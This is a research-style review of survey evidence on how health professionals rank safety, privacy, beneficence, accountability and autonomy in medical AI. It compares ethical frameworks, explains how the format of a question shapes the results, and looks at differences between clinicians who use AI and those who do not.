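# What health professionals value in medical AI: survey evidence on safety, privacy, beneficence, accountability and human autonomy

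## The values in question and how surveys measure them

Medical artificial intelligence (AI) is software that performs health care tasks that would otherwise need a trained person's judgement, such as finding a tumour on a scan or summarising a patient's record. Researchers survey doctors, nurses and other health professionals about which values matter most to them when such software enters their work. The values that recur in these surveys are safety, privacy, benefit to the patient, accountability for mistakes, and the freedom of patients and professionals to decide for themselves. Developers often have to favour one of these over another, for example when stronger privacy protection makes a system less effective. In *Barriers and Facilitators to Health Care AI Adoption*, a survey of the public and health professionals in Wales, Pruski, Woolley and Withers (2025) point out that the technology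 may go unused if clinicians or patients disagree with how these values are balanced.

Medical AI in 2026 covers several kinds of software. Some systems read X-rays and other scans, often as a second reader beside a radiologist. Others estimate a patient's risk or suggest a diagnosis or treatment. Programs built on large language models draft visit notes and replies to patients' messages, and chatbots answer health questions from professionals and patients. In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence*, conducted in January and February, 72 percent of responding US physicians had brought at least one AI use into their practice. The association's headline figure of 81 percent, in *AI usage among doctors doubles as confidence in technology grows*, also includes the 9 percent who were uncertain which AI uses their practice offered. Paperwork and summaries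 of medical research were the most common uses, and help with diagnosis was much less common.

Survey answers depend a good deal on what respondents take "AI" to mean, and surveys define the term differently. Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Health Care Professionals' Perceptions of AI in Clinical Practice*, told staff at two US health systems that AI meant large language models. Pruski and colleagues asked respondents to keep in mind a hypothetical system that learns from patients' reports of how they did after treatment. A privacy question in the first survey brings to mind typing patient details into a chatbot, whereas in the second it concerns data that the Welsh health service already collects.

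### The lists behind the questions

Survey designers seldom invent the values they ask about. They take them from ethical frameworks, and four lists supply most of the vocabulary.

The oldest framework comes from medical ethics, where Tom Beauchamp and James Childress set out four principles in 1979. A principle here is a value written into a framework as a duty. *Ethics of AI in healthcare* (Gorelik, Li and colleagues, 2025) defines the four by what a professional owes a patient. Beneficence is the duty to act for the patient's good, and non-maleficence is the duty not to cause harm. Respect for autonomy means honouring patients' capacity to hold their own views and to choose by their own values. Justice means distributing the benefits of health care fairly.

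Even the values in this short list overlap. Gorelik and colleagues include minimising potential harm in their definition of beneficence. *The ethical and regulatory framework of medical artificial intelligence* (2026), an ethical analysis of AI for diagnostic images, defines beneficence as balancing a patient's potential risks against the benefits. Both definitions cover part of what most people would call safety.

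Privacy and accountability have no place of their own among the four, so anyone who applies the framework to AI has to decide where they go. Gorelik and colleagues did this for 227 papers on the ethics of AI in health care. They filed privacy under non-maleficence, since a leak of data harms the patient, and accountability under justice. "Quality and safety of care" went under beneficence, and the need for human oversight went under non-maleficence. Each choice is defensible, though another team could have made different ones. (Whether four principles are enough for AI at all is a dispute for a later section.)

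A second list comes from Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019), who collected 84 guideline documents from companies, governments, professional bodies and others, and identified eleven ethical principles in them. Only a few of the documents dealt with health. Transparency appeared in 73 documents, justice and fairness in 68, non-maleficence and responsibility in 60 each, privacy in 47, beneficence in 41, and freedom and autonomy in 34. Trust, sustainability, dignity and solidarity appeared less often. These counts don't measure how much weight the documents gave each principle, and Jobin and colleagues found it unclear which principles should take priority when they conflict. They also found that the documents rarely defined beneficence, responsibility or accountability, and often left privacy undefined. A survey that uses these terms will be similarly vague unless its designers define them.

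The World Health Organization (WHO) convened experts to write principles for health in particular. The ITU's *Ethics and governance of artificial intelligence for health* (2022), an edition of the WHO guidance from the International Telecommunication Union, lists six:

- protection of human autonomy;
- people's well-being and safety, together with the public interest;
- openness about how a system works, in terms that its users can understand;
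- responsibility for how people use a system, and accountability when it goes wrong;
- fair access and freedom from bias;
- AI that answers to real health needs and that health systems can sustain.

The WHO group derived its principles from four basic requirements that match Beauchamp and Childress's principles, though it notes that not everyone accepts that framework as decisive. Its first principle is much wider than the usual idea of patient autonomy. It requires that people stay in full control of medical decisions, that clinicians can override a system, that patients give informed consent, and that governments and companies protect privacy. The group includes privacy because it considers control over sensitive information about oneself part of self-determination, but it adds that privacy also serves to avoid harm.

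The fourth list covers AI of every kind. It comes from the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), written by a group of experts advising the European Union, and has seven requirements: human agency and oversight; technical robustness and safety; privacy and data governance; transparency; diversity, non-discrimination and fairness; societal and environmental well-being; and accountability. Most of these describe properties of a system and the arrangements around it, whereas Beauchamp and Childress describe a person's duties. Safety here includes accuracy, reliability, resistance to attack and a fallback plan for when something goes wrong.

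The table shows where the five values that concern health professionals most directly sit in each list.

| Value | Four principles (1979) | Eleven principles in AI guidelines (2019) | WHO's six principles | EU expert group's seven requirements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | No item of its own; usually under non-maleficence | Part of non-maleficence | Joined with well-being and the public interest | Joined with technical robustness |
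| Privacy | No item of its own | Separate item | Part of autonomy | Separate item, with data governance |
| Beneficence | Separate item | Separate item | Part of well-being and safety | No direct item; nearest is societal and environmental well-being |
| Accountability | No item of its own | Part of responsibility, along with liability | Separate item, with responsibility | Separate item |
| Human autonomy | Respect for the patient's autonomy | Freedom and autonomy, including consent | Patients' choices, clinicians' power to override, and human control | Human agency and oversight |

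Safety is listed less consistently than the other values. A survey based on the European list will offer it as an item, probably one that includes accuracy. A survey based on the 2019 guideline review will offer non-maleficence, and respondents who care most that the software does not miss cancers must recognise their concern in that term. Some surveys offer both. If respondents must rank the items or choose a few, support for safety may be split between the two, which can make it look less important than it is.

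The word "autonomy" covers at least three things. Patient autonomy is the patient's right to make informed choices about care, including whether AI plays a part in it. Clinician autonomy is the professional's freedom to depart from a recommendation. Human control means that a person makes the final decision or can overrule it. A hospital could secure human control by giving one senior doctor a veto, yet leave the patient and the junior doctor with no say. A high score for "autonomy" therefore means little unless one knows which meaning respondents were asked to rate.

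### Values, concerns, attitudes and conditions for adoption

A value is something a respondent considers important in a medical AI system or its use. The direct way to measure it is to ask respondents how important it is, but many surveys cited as evidence of what professionals value measured something else.

Survey questions about concern measure worry, which depends on both how much a person cares about something and how likely she thinks it is to go wrong. Chen and colleagues, for instance, had respondents tick every area in which the use of AI in health care concerned them. A nurse may regard privacy as essential and still leave that box empty because she trusts her hospital's systems. The American Medical Association asked physicians separately about their privacy concerns with tools that their own institution provides and with tools from elsewhere. This distinction is useful because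 a physician can value privacy equally in both cases and still worry more about one.

Attitude questions measure respondents' opinions of AI as a whole or of one of its uses. Pruski and colleagues asked whether respondents generally supported health care AI, opposed it or were uncertain. Chen and colleagues asked, "How much would you trust AI in giving a health diagnosis?" Two doctors can give the same answer to an attitude question for different reasons. One may oppose a system because she thinks it is unsafe, and the other because he thinks it will make his patients feel like data.

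A condition for adoption is something that would have to be in place before a professional would use a technology. The American Medical Association asked physicians how important each of 21 attributes of AI tools would be in bringing such tools into their practice. The attributes included validation of safety and efficacy by a trusted body, coverage under standard malpractice insurance, smooth integration with electronic health records, and use by other physicians they knew. Validation comes close to a value, while integration with health records is mostly a matter of convenience. Other researchers call such conditions facilitators or prerequisites. *The Perceptions of Potential Prerequisites for Artificial Intelligence in Danish General Practice* (2025) reports interviews with family doctors about prerequisites for using AI. The interviews used vignettes, or short invented cases, because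 Danish general practice had no validated AI tool in use for the doctors to judge.

The Welsh questionnaire contains all four kinds of question. Respondents ranked ten ethical principles (values), ranked barriers such as a lack of reassurance about the system's performance in their own patient group (concerns), stated their general position on health care AI (attitude), and ranked facilitators such as national guidance that covers legal liability (conditions). Most studies are narrower. *Clinicians' Attitudes and Perceptions on the Adoption of AI* (2026), a review of research on mental health care, extracted findings on attitudes, perceptions, beliefs, perceived benefits and risks, governance issues and training needs. Inferring values from such findings requires a further assumption. One example, that people worry most about what they value most, is plausible in many cases but wrong in some.

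### Question formats

The simplest format is rating, in which respondents score each value separately. A typical question would be: "How important is patient privacy in a medical AI system, from 1 (very unimportant) to 10 (very important)?" Respondents in *Advancing artificial intelligence ethics in health and genomics*, a survey of the South Korean public, scored 17 principles on such a scale, and the researchers converted the scores to a 100-point scale. Rating can show that people consider every value on a list important, or none of them. But people find it hard to give ethical principles low scores. Fernholz, Ermakova and colleagues (2024), in *User-driven prioritization of ethical principles for artificial intelligence systems*, observe that people may easily call all of them most important, in which case the ranking depends on small differences between high averages. People also use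 scales differently, so one person's 8 may be another's 10.

Ranking prevents ties by asking respondents to put the principles in order, from most to least important. Pruski and colleagues chose this format because they wanted results that developers could act on. They took the principles from Jobin and colleagues' list but dropped trust, partly because their survey software allowed no more than ten options and partly because their advisers saw trust as the result of getting the other ten right. The software shuffled the options to reduce the effect of their order on the rankings.

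Ranking measures only relative position. Ten ranks always add up to 55, so every respondent's average rank is 5.5, whether they care strongly about all ten principles or about none. A respondent may still insist on the principle they rank last. Someone who sees no difference between two principles must still rank one above the other. Because a rise for one item forces a fall for another, the ranks are not statistically independent, which is why Pruski and colleagues ran no significance tests on them. Rating and ranking often produce a similar order, but not always, and the next section covers cases where the format matters.

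Busy clinicians can answer quickly when they only have to choose a few items from a list, as in "Which two of these eight values matter most to you?" The American Medical Association used a top-two question to ask what kinds of help physicians wanted in evaluating AI tools. The limit on choices can strongly affect the results. If every respondent ranked privacy third, it would score zero percent on a top-two question and 100 percent on a top-three question. "Select all that apply", which Chen and colleagues used for concerns, has no limit and works more like a rating with only two possible scores.

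Fernholz and colleagues used a more elaborate version called best-worst scaling. Respondents see a small set of principles and mark the most and least important, then repeat this with further sets until every principle has been compared several times. If a set holds four principles and a respondent marks A as most important and D as least, then A is ranked above the other three, and B and C are both ranked above D. One answer therefore gives the order within five of the six possible pairs. Each principle's score is the number of "most" marks it received minus the number of "least" marks. The respondents were potential users of AI, and the cases included hospital robots alongside recruitment, policing and self-driving cars, so the study is more useful for understanding the method than for learning what health professionals think.

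In a choice experiment the respondent never sees the name of a value. She chooses between described systems that serve different values to different degrees. For example: "System A detects 95 of 100 cancers and sends the images to an outside company. System B detects 90 of 100 and keeps the images in the hospital. Which would you use?" Researchers vary the features over many such pairs and fit a statistical model to the choices. In its simplest form the model gives each system a worth,

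V = a × (cancers detected per 100) + b × (1 if the images stay in the hospital, 0 if not),

and treats the probability of choosing A over B as 1 / (1 + e^−(V_A − V_B)), so that the better system usually wins but not every time. The ratio b/a is then an exchange rate between the two values. Suppose the choices give a = 0.1 and b = 0.5. Respondents would on average give up five detected cancers in every hundred to keep the images in the hospital, and would split evenly between the two systems above.

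Importance inferred in this way is a revealed priority, whereas a stated priority is what a person reports when asked directly. The systems are still imaginary, and choosing one has no consequences for the respondent. Pruski and colleagues used a much simpler, related method when they asked whether respondents would prefer more professional input into decisions or a faster, more automated process. A single question like that shows which option people prefer, but not how much delay they would accept for more professional input.

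Unlike all of these methods, Q-methodology looks for shared viewpoints among people instead of a score for each value. Researchers first collect what people say about a topic and reduce it to a set of short statements. One card might read, "A doctor should be able to overrule the system without giving a reason." Participants then sort the cards from those they most disagree with to those they most agree with. *What results to disclose, when, and who decides?*, a study of health professionals' views on a genetic test in pregnancy, points out that sorting makes people weigh each statement against the others, whereas an ordinary agree-or-disagree questionnaire presents statements one at a time.

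The analysis then correlates participants' card arrangements with one another. If two nurses and a surgeon arrange the cards in much the same way, a factor analysis groups them together, and the software merges their sorts into a single typical one, which the researchers interpret using what participants said while sorting. A viewpoint might combine great trust in AI for paperwork with firm opposition to using it for diagnosis, a pattern that averages across the whole sample would hide. *Healthcare professionals' views on patient-centered care in hospitals* applied the method to hospital staff, and *Typology of civil engineers' mental model about artificial intelligence* (2026) used it to study engineers' views of AI. Researchers choose participants for variety rather than representativeness, so a Q study can establish that a viewpoint exists among nurses and describe it in detail, but it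 cannot estimate how many nurses hold it.

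## Which values health professionals rank highest

Health professionals in Wales ranked beneficence first, non-maleficence second and environmental impact last when Pruski and colleagues asked them to order ten ethical principles for health care AI. Few studies ask professionals to rank values directly. Others ask them to sort statements, name their main concern or talk to an interviewer, and the leading values differ between studies partly because the methods differ.

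### The Welsh ranking of ten principles

The Welsh survey ran online from 4 December 2024 to 4 March 2025. It received 309 responses, 179 from members of the public and 130 from registered health professionals who take part in treatment decisions. Doctors and dentists were the largest professional group (32 people), followed by health care scientists (29). The Cardiff-based researchers shared the link through social media, professional forums and posters, and anyone eligible could answer. Most of the professionals (85 of 130) came from the Cardiff and Vale health board. Men made up 39 percent of the professionals, compared with 23 percent of the NHS workforce in Wales.

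Autonomy ranked third, after beneficence and non-maleficence, followed by responsibility and dignity. Confidentiality, transparency and fairness ranked sixth to eighth, solidarity ninth and environmental impact tenth. The public ranked the principles in much the same order, with the same ones at the top and the same two at the bottom. Autonomy here covers patient autonomy, clinician autonomy and human control, because Pruski and colleagues connect its high rank both with a wish to be able to refuse AI and with a wish for professionals to keep their part in decisions.

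The list included both beneficence and non-maleficence, which are closely related. A full ranking lets a respondent put them first and second, so the overlap does little to lower either one's rank, but it pushes the values below them down one place. If the list had merged them into a single item about helping and not harming patients, autonomy would probably have come second of nine.

The professionals' order looks quite different from the emphasis in published guidelines, where Jobin and colleagues found transparency and fairness far more often than beneficence. Pruski and colleagues suggest that transparency is easier to write into a guideline or a law, whereas the good a system does depends on how a hospital introduces it, how staff use it and whether the training data resemble the patients. Academic writing has a similar emphasis to the guidelines. Of the 673 studies in the systematic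 review *Responsible artificial intelligence in healthcare*, 333 discussed inclusiveness and equity in depth, 304 discussed transparency in depth, and only 177 did so for well-being, safety and the public interest. This doesn't necessarily mean that researchers and clinicians disagree. Hardly anyone disputes that a medical tool should help patients, so there may be less to write about that principle.

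Respondents who opposed health care AI instead put autonomy first and beneficence sixth, and they ranked dignity and responsibility higher than other respondents did. However, only eight of the 130 professionals were opponents. If one of the eight moved beneficence from first place to tenth, the group's average rank for it would shift by about 1.1 places, compared with 0.07 for all 130 professionals. Without significance tests, the main support for the pattern is that the 23 opponents among the public showed similar tendencies. The meaning of the low rank for beneficence is also somewhat uncertain, because someone who expects AI to do patients no good has little reason to put its benefits first, even if she cares most about the patient's good.

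The same professionals also ranked five conditions for adoption and five barriers to it. National guidance that covers legal liability came first among the conditions, followed by evidence of effectiveness, clarity about where data go, convenient training and yes-or-no recommendations. The top barrier was a lack of reassurance about performance in their own patient group, followed by a lack of stakeholder input into development and limits on clinicians' freedom to decide. The list of conditions alone could give the impression that Welsh clinicians care more about their legal position than about whether the software works.

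Pruski and colleagues built these short lists with the help of lay members and a steering group, in one case cutting 46 candidate options to five. Some respondents told them afterwards that the options did not include what mattered most to them, so the questionnaire also had free-text boxes. In these, professionals most often gave unintended or negative consequences as the top barrier, and evidence that the technology works as the top facilitator. Those answers fit the ranking of principles well, since both concern what happens to patients. However, many respondents wrote about chatbots and other kinds of AI instead of the system that the questionnaire described, so the ranking is probably better read as a view of health care AI in general than of that one system.

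### Four viewpoints among doctors

Martinho, Kroesen and Chorus (2021), in *A healthy debate*, used Q-methodology, the card-sorting method described above, to look for distinct viewpoints among 77 doctors from thirteen specialties in the Netherlands, Portugal and the United States. They collected 353 statements about health care AI from research papers, popular science, professional associations, consulting firms and blogs. They grouped these under fifteen themes, most of them from a review of 22 AI ethics guidelines, and kept 40 statements. Each doctor placed all 40 on a grid from −5 (strongest disagreement) to +5 (strongest agreement). The grid had two places at each end and six in the middle, so nobody could give +5 to more than two statements.

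The analysis produced four typical arrangements of the cards. Of the 77 doctors, 47 sorted their cards closely enough to only one arrangement to help define it. The other 30 matched more than one arrangement or none. The table gives the typical scores for some of the statements, which have been shortened.

| Statement | AI is a helpful tool | Rules are crucial | Ethics is enough | AI must be explainable |
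|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors must take part in designing health care AI | 5 | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| Medical ethics must bind AI developers | 4 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Privacy should not be the highest priority | 0 | −4 | −5 | −3 |
| No AI in health care without clear rules on data | 2 | 4 | −3 | 2 |
| AI companies should not be liable for medical errors | −2 | −5 | −4 | −2 |
| Big companies in health care are undesirable | −2 | 1 | −5 | −1 |
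| Clinicians must understand how an AI tool decides | −2 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| AI products need randomised clinical trials | 3 | 5 | 5 | −1 |
| Equity and inclusion should be the top priority | 0 | 2 | −1 | 1 |

Doctors with the first viewpoint welcome AI because it frees them to do the work they trained for. They firmly reject the claim that it will reduce doctors' autonomy and authority (−5), and they expect doctors who use AI to replace those who do not (+4). Doctors with the second viewpoint distrust technology companies and demand regulation. They worry about monopolies and who will own medical data, and they want companies to carry liability even if this slows development. Doctors with the third viewpoint trust companies that follow bioethical principles and see less need for detailed rules. The fourth group believes that doctors have to understand the tools they use and are willing to learn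 how.

The "rules" and "ethics" groups both strongly reject the statement that privacy should not be the highest priority, but they disagree about how to protect it. The "rules" group wants no AI in health care until there are clear rules on data (+4), while the "ethics" group disagrees (−3). A survey that asked only how important privacy is would record high scores for both groups and miss this difference.

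The groups also differ on when doctors can rely on a system. The first three want randomised trials, in which chance decides which patients receive the technology. The fourth is slightly opposed to requiring them and cares more about understanding how the tool reaches its results. The first group sees little need for such explanations and mildly agrees that doctors have always trusted machines whose workings they don't understand, such as MRI scanners. Martinho and colleagues consider this comparison weak because the makers of an MRI scanner understand its physics even if few doctors do, whereas even the developers of an AI system may be unable to explain a particular result.

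All four groups placed the statements on fairness near the middle, apart from a few clear disagreements. Martinho and colleagues consider three explanations: doctors may know little about bias, they may not find it pressing, or the statements may have been poorly chosen. The wording makes the last explanation plausible. Two of the statements were predictions that AI will probably reduce inequalities and that it will increase discrimination. A doctor who thinks fairness is essential but does not know what AI will do would put both in the middle. Another statement described equity as "the top priority", and a doctor can value equity highly without ranking it first.

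The study may have missed other viewpoints because the researchers found most participants by writing to doctors who had recently published scientific papers. No one with medical training helped select the 40 statements, which the researchers acknowledge as a weakness. They also submitted the paper in February 2021, before chatbots built on large language models were widely used.

### What doctors mention when there is no list

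Interviews let doctors bring up whatever they like, which avoids the problem of a badly chosen list. Kahraman, Aktas and colleagues (2024), in *Physicians’ ethical concerns about artificial intelligence in medicine*, interviewed 25 doctors at a university in Turkey, only five of whom had used medical AI. When asked where medicine uses AI, the doctors most often named radiology and robot-assisted surgery. The researchers then counted from the transcripts how many doctors had referred to each of a set of ethical principles.

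Doctors mentioned privacy and confidentiality most often (57.9 percent), followed by benefit and harm (52.6 percent) and responsibility (42.1 percent). Informed consent and the sharing of benefits were at 21.1 percent each, respect for autonomy, justice and human rights at 10.5 percent each, and honesty at 5.3 percent. These percentages correspond to whole numbers of people if the total is 19, but not if it is 25, which suggests that the count leaves out six interviews. On that basis, 11 doctors mentioned privacy and 10 mentioned benefit or harm, so privacy ranked first by only one doctor.

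The low figure for autonomy also calls for some caution. A large majority of the interviewees wanted doctors to supervise AI and a person to make the final decision, and the paper's subtitle quotes one of them saying so. Kahraman and colleagues reported these remarks in a separate analysis of themes, under the limitations of AI, and counted informed consent as a separate principle. If they had counted both as autonomy, as the World Health Organization's definition would allow, autonomy might have ranked near the top. Respondents who aren't given a list of values can choose their own topics, but the ranking still depends on how researchers group their remarks.

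How often health professionals mention a value is also an uncertain guide to how important it is to them. Stories about privacy come to mind easily when someone asks about computers and patient data. One doctor, for example, described a patient with AIDS whose diagnosis becomes known wherever he goes. Professionals may not mention that a diagnosis should be correct because it seems too obvious.

### How the format changes the order

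The South Korean survey of the public, *Advancing artificial intelligence ethics in health and genomics*, found very small differences between the top ratings. In January 2023 a polling company asked 1,002 adults to rate 17 principles. On the 100-point scale, privacy scored 83.9, safety and security 83.7, legal duties 83.4 and accountability 83.3. (The paper's abstract calls the fourth "responsiveness", apparently by mistake.) If individual scores typically lay about 15 points from the average, the standard error of each average would be 15/√1002, or about half a point, which is more than the 0.2-point gap between privacy and safety. It would be safer to report the four as tied than to rank privacy first.

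The same respondents said which principles should take priority in five uses of AI. Safety led for diagnosis, help with doctors' decisions and treatment, while privacy led for managing one's own health and medical consultation. Adding each principle's percentages across the five uses gives totals, not shares of respondents, of 71.0 for safety, 62.7 for reliability and 58.8 for privacy. Privacy, first in the ratings, was third by this measure, and accountability, fourth in the ratings, was not in the top three for any use. The change of format and the mention of specific uses may both have contributed to these differences, but the survey cannot separate their effects.

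Even with identical opinions, the way researchers summarise the answers can decide the winner. Take an invented group of nurses who rank ten values. Forty percent rank clinician autonomy first and sixty percent rank it eighth, while every nurse ranks safety third. The average rank of autonomy is

0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 8 = 5.2,

and the average rank of safety is 3, so safety comes out well ahead. Other ways of asking or counting give other results.

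| Question or summary | Clinician autonomy | Safety | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average rank (lower is better) | 5.2 | 3.0 | Safety |
| "Choose the most important" | 40% | 0% | Autonomy |
| "Choose the three most important" | 40% | 100% | Safety |
| Average of 1/rank (higher is better) | 0.475 | 0.333 | Autonomy |

Autonomy would win the "choose one" question if each of the other eight values got less than 40 percent of first choices. Safety would get no votes, although every nurse in the group ranks it above seven other values.

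The last line of the table averages the reciprocals of the ranks (1 for first place, 1/2 for second, 1/8 for eighth), which gives first places a lot of weight. The charts in the Welsh paper show "the reciprocal of the rank", which could mean this average or 1 divided by the average rank. Dividing 1 by the average rank always puts the values in the same order as the average rank does, but averaging the reciprocals can move a value up if a minority ranked it first. The choice could affect where autonomy places, because opponents of AI ranked it first and other respondents ranked it lower.

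*How Different Groups Prioritize Ethical Values for Responsible AI* (2022) reports a survey in which people picked the five most important of twelve values for AI systems of any kind, a format between rating and ranking. In a sample that matched the US census, 76 percent picked safety, and more than 60 percent picked each of performance, privacy and accountability. These shares are well above the 42 percent (5/12) expected if everyone had picked at random. People who work on AI were less likely than the public to pick safety and performance, and more likely to pick fairness, inclusiveness, dignity and solidarity. Because the two groups chose differently from the same list in the same format, one cannot assume that nurses and doctors share the priorities of either.

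The results of choice experiments are just as hard to generalize. *Attitudes Towards the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* reports one from Singapore, apparently with members of the public. Who bears responsibility for treatment decisions accounted for 31.5 percent of the total importance, explainability for 27.7 percent and testing for discrimination for 15.9 percent. Researchers usually calculate such percentages by dividing the difference in worth between the best and worst versions of a feature by the sum of these differences over all features. The percentages therefore depend on which features the designers include and how far apart they set the versions. Accuracy will look unimportant if one system detects 94 percent of cancers and another 95 percent, but very important if the figures are 60 and 95.

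The features that choice experiments ask respondents to compare vary considerably. *Preferences for AI-Enabled Health Care Technologies*, a systematic review of these experiments, collected 163 features, of which 60 concerned usability, 45 concerned performance, and the other 58 covered ethical concerns, cost and clinical application. An experiment cannot show whether respondents would give up convenience for privacy unless the systems they choose between differ in privacy.

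### Other surveys of doctors, and what recurs

Two further surveys come closer to showing what doctors put first, though both measured concerns rather than values. Alhazmi (2025), in *Understanding Physician Attitudes Toward AI in Clinical Decision-Making*, surveyed 201 physicians in Saudi Arabia between February and April 2025. Bias was the key ethical concern for 68 of them, privacy for 51, patient autonomy for 42 and liability for 40. These numbers add up to 201, so each physician seems to have chosen one answer. The list did not include safety or benefit to the patient. A physician who feared wrong diagnoses may have chosen "bias" as the nearest option, because a biased system makes more mistakes with some patients than with others.

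In Alhazmi's questionnaire, only 21 percent of respondents chose patient autonomy as the key concern, but 90 percent agreed that patients' informed consent, a central part of autonomy, is important when AI contributes to a clinical decision. The difference reflects the question format, since respondents could agree that consent is important without giving up another option, while choosing one key concern meant passing over three others. An article that reported only one of these figures could make Saudi physicians seem either devoted to patient autonomy or fairly indifferent to it.

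Alhazmi's sample, recruited through hospital posters and social media, raises some questions. Fifteen respondents gave their age as 18 to 25 and their education level as a diploma, which is unusual for licensed physicians with at least three years of experience.

*Portraying Ethical Risks of Medical AI* found that 600 physicians in China were mainly concerned about data and privacy, unclear accountability and damage to trust between physicians and patients. More than 67 percent were strongly concerned about data security and leaks. The paper relates this to local conditions, including a data protection law that is still new in practice and physician-patient relationships that rest heavily on personal trust. If that is right, physicians elsewhere could value privacy just as much but report less concern.

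The table sets the studies of professionals beside the three surveys of other groups.

| Study | Respondents | List | Format | What came out highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pruski and colleagues | 130 health professionals, Wales | Ten ethical principles | Full ranking | Beneficence, non-maleficence, autonomy, responsibility |
| Martinho and colleagues | 77 doctors, three countries | 40 statements | Sorting by agreement | Doctors' part in design; medical ethics for developers |
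| Kahraman and colleagues | 25 doctors, Turkey | None during the interview | Count of mentions | Privacy, benefit and harm, responsibility |
| Alhazmi | 201 physicians, Saudi Arabia | Four ethical concerns | One choice, it seems | Bias, then privacy |
| *Portraying Ethical Risks of Medical AI* | 600 physicians, China | Ethical risks | Strength of concern | Data and privacy, accountability, trust |
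| *Advancing artificial intelligence ethics in health and genomics* | 1,002 members of the public, South Korea | 17 principles | Rating from 1 to 10 | Privacy, safety, legal duties, accountability |
| *How Different Groups Prioritize Ethical Values for Responsible AI* | US public | Twelve values for AI | Pick five | Safety |
| *Attitudes Towards the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* | Apparently the public, Singapore | Features of an AI system | Choice experiment | Doctor's responsibility, explainability |

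Health professionals most consistently place the effect on patients at or near the top, both when ranking principles in Wales and when speaking freely in interviews in Turkey. Surveys of the public in South Korea and the US found a similar priority for safety. The main exception is the Saudi survey, which did not offer physicians this option. The evidence is modest because it rests on one ranking by volunteers and one set of interviews in which a single doctor's answers could have changed the order.

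The ranking of privacy varies more between studies. Privacy ranks first in Turkey and China and second in Saudi Arabia, but in Wales confidentiality ranked no higher than sixth. National differences may explain some of this, but the type of question probably explains more, because the Chinese and Saudi surveys asked about concerns and the Turkish interviews also focused on risks. A leak of patient data is easy to fear, but the Welsh respondents had to decide whether to put confidentiality above helping the patient.

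Accountability usually ranks in the upper half. It came fourth of ten in Wales, third in the Turkish interviews and among the top three concerns in China. But liability, its narrower legal form, came last of four in Saudi Arabia.

The importance given to fairness varied most across the studies. It was in the lower half of the Welsh ranking, few of the Turkish doctors mentioned justice, and the doctors in the Q study were mostly neutral about it. It came first in Saudi Arabia, where it was called bias. Part of the difference may come from the wording, since "bias" suggests a faulty instrument and "fairness" suggests a question of social policy. Wording may also matter for the value at the bottom of the Welsh ranking, environmental impact. Pruski and colleagues asked only about this part of what other lists call sustainability, so a clinician who ranked it last may care a great deal whether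 her hospital can afford to keep a system running. A value can also rank low and still matter to respondents. Inclusivity was among the lower-rated principles in South Korea, but it scored 76.6 out of 100.

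## How answers differ with experience of AI

No published survey seems to have asked health professionals with and without experience of AI to rate or rank the same list of ethical values. Pruski and colleagues split their Welsh ranking by attitude to AI, but this doesn't measure experience, since doctors who use AI every day can still dislike it. The evidence on experience is therefore indirect and comes from surveys that compared the concerns, enthusiasm or expectations of users and non-users. Users are generally more favourable to AI. In the one study that compared specific concerns, users were much less worried than non-users about confidentiality and liability, but similarly worried about errors.

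### Concerns of users and non-users in a Romanian hospital

The closest comparison comes from *Trusted but Not Fully Verified*, a survey at a large hospital in Timișoara. Stoiacovici, Tănase and colleagues (2026) invited 315 doctors, nurses and public health specialists to take part between January and March 2026, and analysed answers from 126. They counted 56 people as regular users, who had used a program such as ChatGPT at least once a week in the previous three months to draft, edit, summarise or translate clinical documents. The comparison group was the other 70, 23 of whom had used such a program occasionally. Everyone answered the same eight yes-or-no items.

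| Item | Regular users (56) | Non-users (70) | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concern about factual errors | 73.2% | 77.1% | 0.698 |
| Concern about patient confidentiality | 30.4% | 65.7% | below 0.001 |
| Insufficient training | 33.9% | 62.9% | 0.005 |
| No institutional policy | 60.7% | 55.7% | 0.698 |
| Patients should be told about AI use | 53.6% | 51.4% | 0.811 |
| Poor fit with hospital software | 60.7% | 51.4% | 0.476 |
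| Fear of legal liability | 25.0% | 50.0% | 0.011 |
| Weak performance in Romanian | 51.8% | 40.0% | 0.373 |

The p-values come from chi-squared tests, which measure how far the counts depart from those expected if both groups held the same views. Running eight tests raises the chance of a false positive, so the researchers adjusted the p-values upwards. After the adjustment, only the differences on confidentiality, training and liability remained clear.

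Errors are the top concern among both regular users and non-users. Confidentiality ranks second among non-users and seventh of eight among regular users. These rankings measure concern, not importance, so the two groups could care equally about confidentiality but disagree about how much the software endangers it. They did rate that risk differently on a separate scale from 0 to 100, where regular users averaged 55.5 and non-users 67.5.

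They may also use the software in ways that carry different risks. Stoiacovici and colleagues did not ask whether users typed in identifiable patient data. A doctor who removes names first has less reason to worry than one who pastes in a whole record. The researchers also point out that some users may misunderstand what happens to the text they enter.

The groups are small, so the similar figures for errors do not rule out a moderate difference. The 95 percent interval for the gap runs from about 19 points lower among users to 11 points higher. Users and non-users probably also had different reasons for their answers. Of the regular users, 64 percent had come across at least one AI error that could have affected a patient's care. Many non-users could only judge by what they had heard or seen from colleagues.

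Encountering AI's failures may affect users differently from using AI without trouble. Users who had met a serious error reported checking 74.1 percent of the program's drafts line by line, compared with 63.5 percent among users who had not. This may also be because people who check more find more errors. Users who trusted the output more tended to check less of it. A comparison of users with non-users groups together people who have had no trouble with AI and people who have caught a wrong drug dose in a discharge letter.

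### Enthusiasm and expectations in Germany and the United States

*Physicians' Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence in Medicine* (Heinrichs, Kies and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 498 physicians in Germany, conducted between February 2021 and January 2022, before the release of ChatGPT. The questionnaire presented AI mainly as an aid to diagnosis, such as software that looks for patterns in scans. 160 respondents (32.1 percent) used AI for medical purposes, another 153 planned to, and 182 did not use it or plan to.

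Twelve items about feelings and opinions formed two scales. One measured enthusiasm, including curiosity and the belief that AI can support physicians effectively. The other measured scepticism and apprehension, including the fear of losing control at work. Neither scale measured an ethical value, although the fear of losing control is closely related to clinician autonomy.

The researchers compared groups by mean rank, which is a group's average position when all respondents are ordered from the lowest score to the highest. Because 495 people answered the question about use, a group with typical views would have a mean rank of 248. Physicians with no plans to use AI had a mean rank of 196 on enthusiasm, compared with 254 for users and 304 for those who planned to use it.

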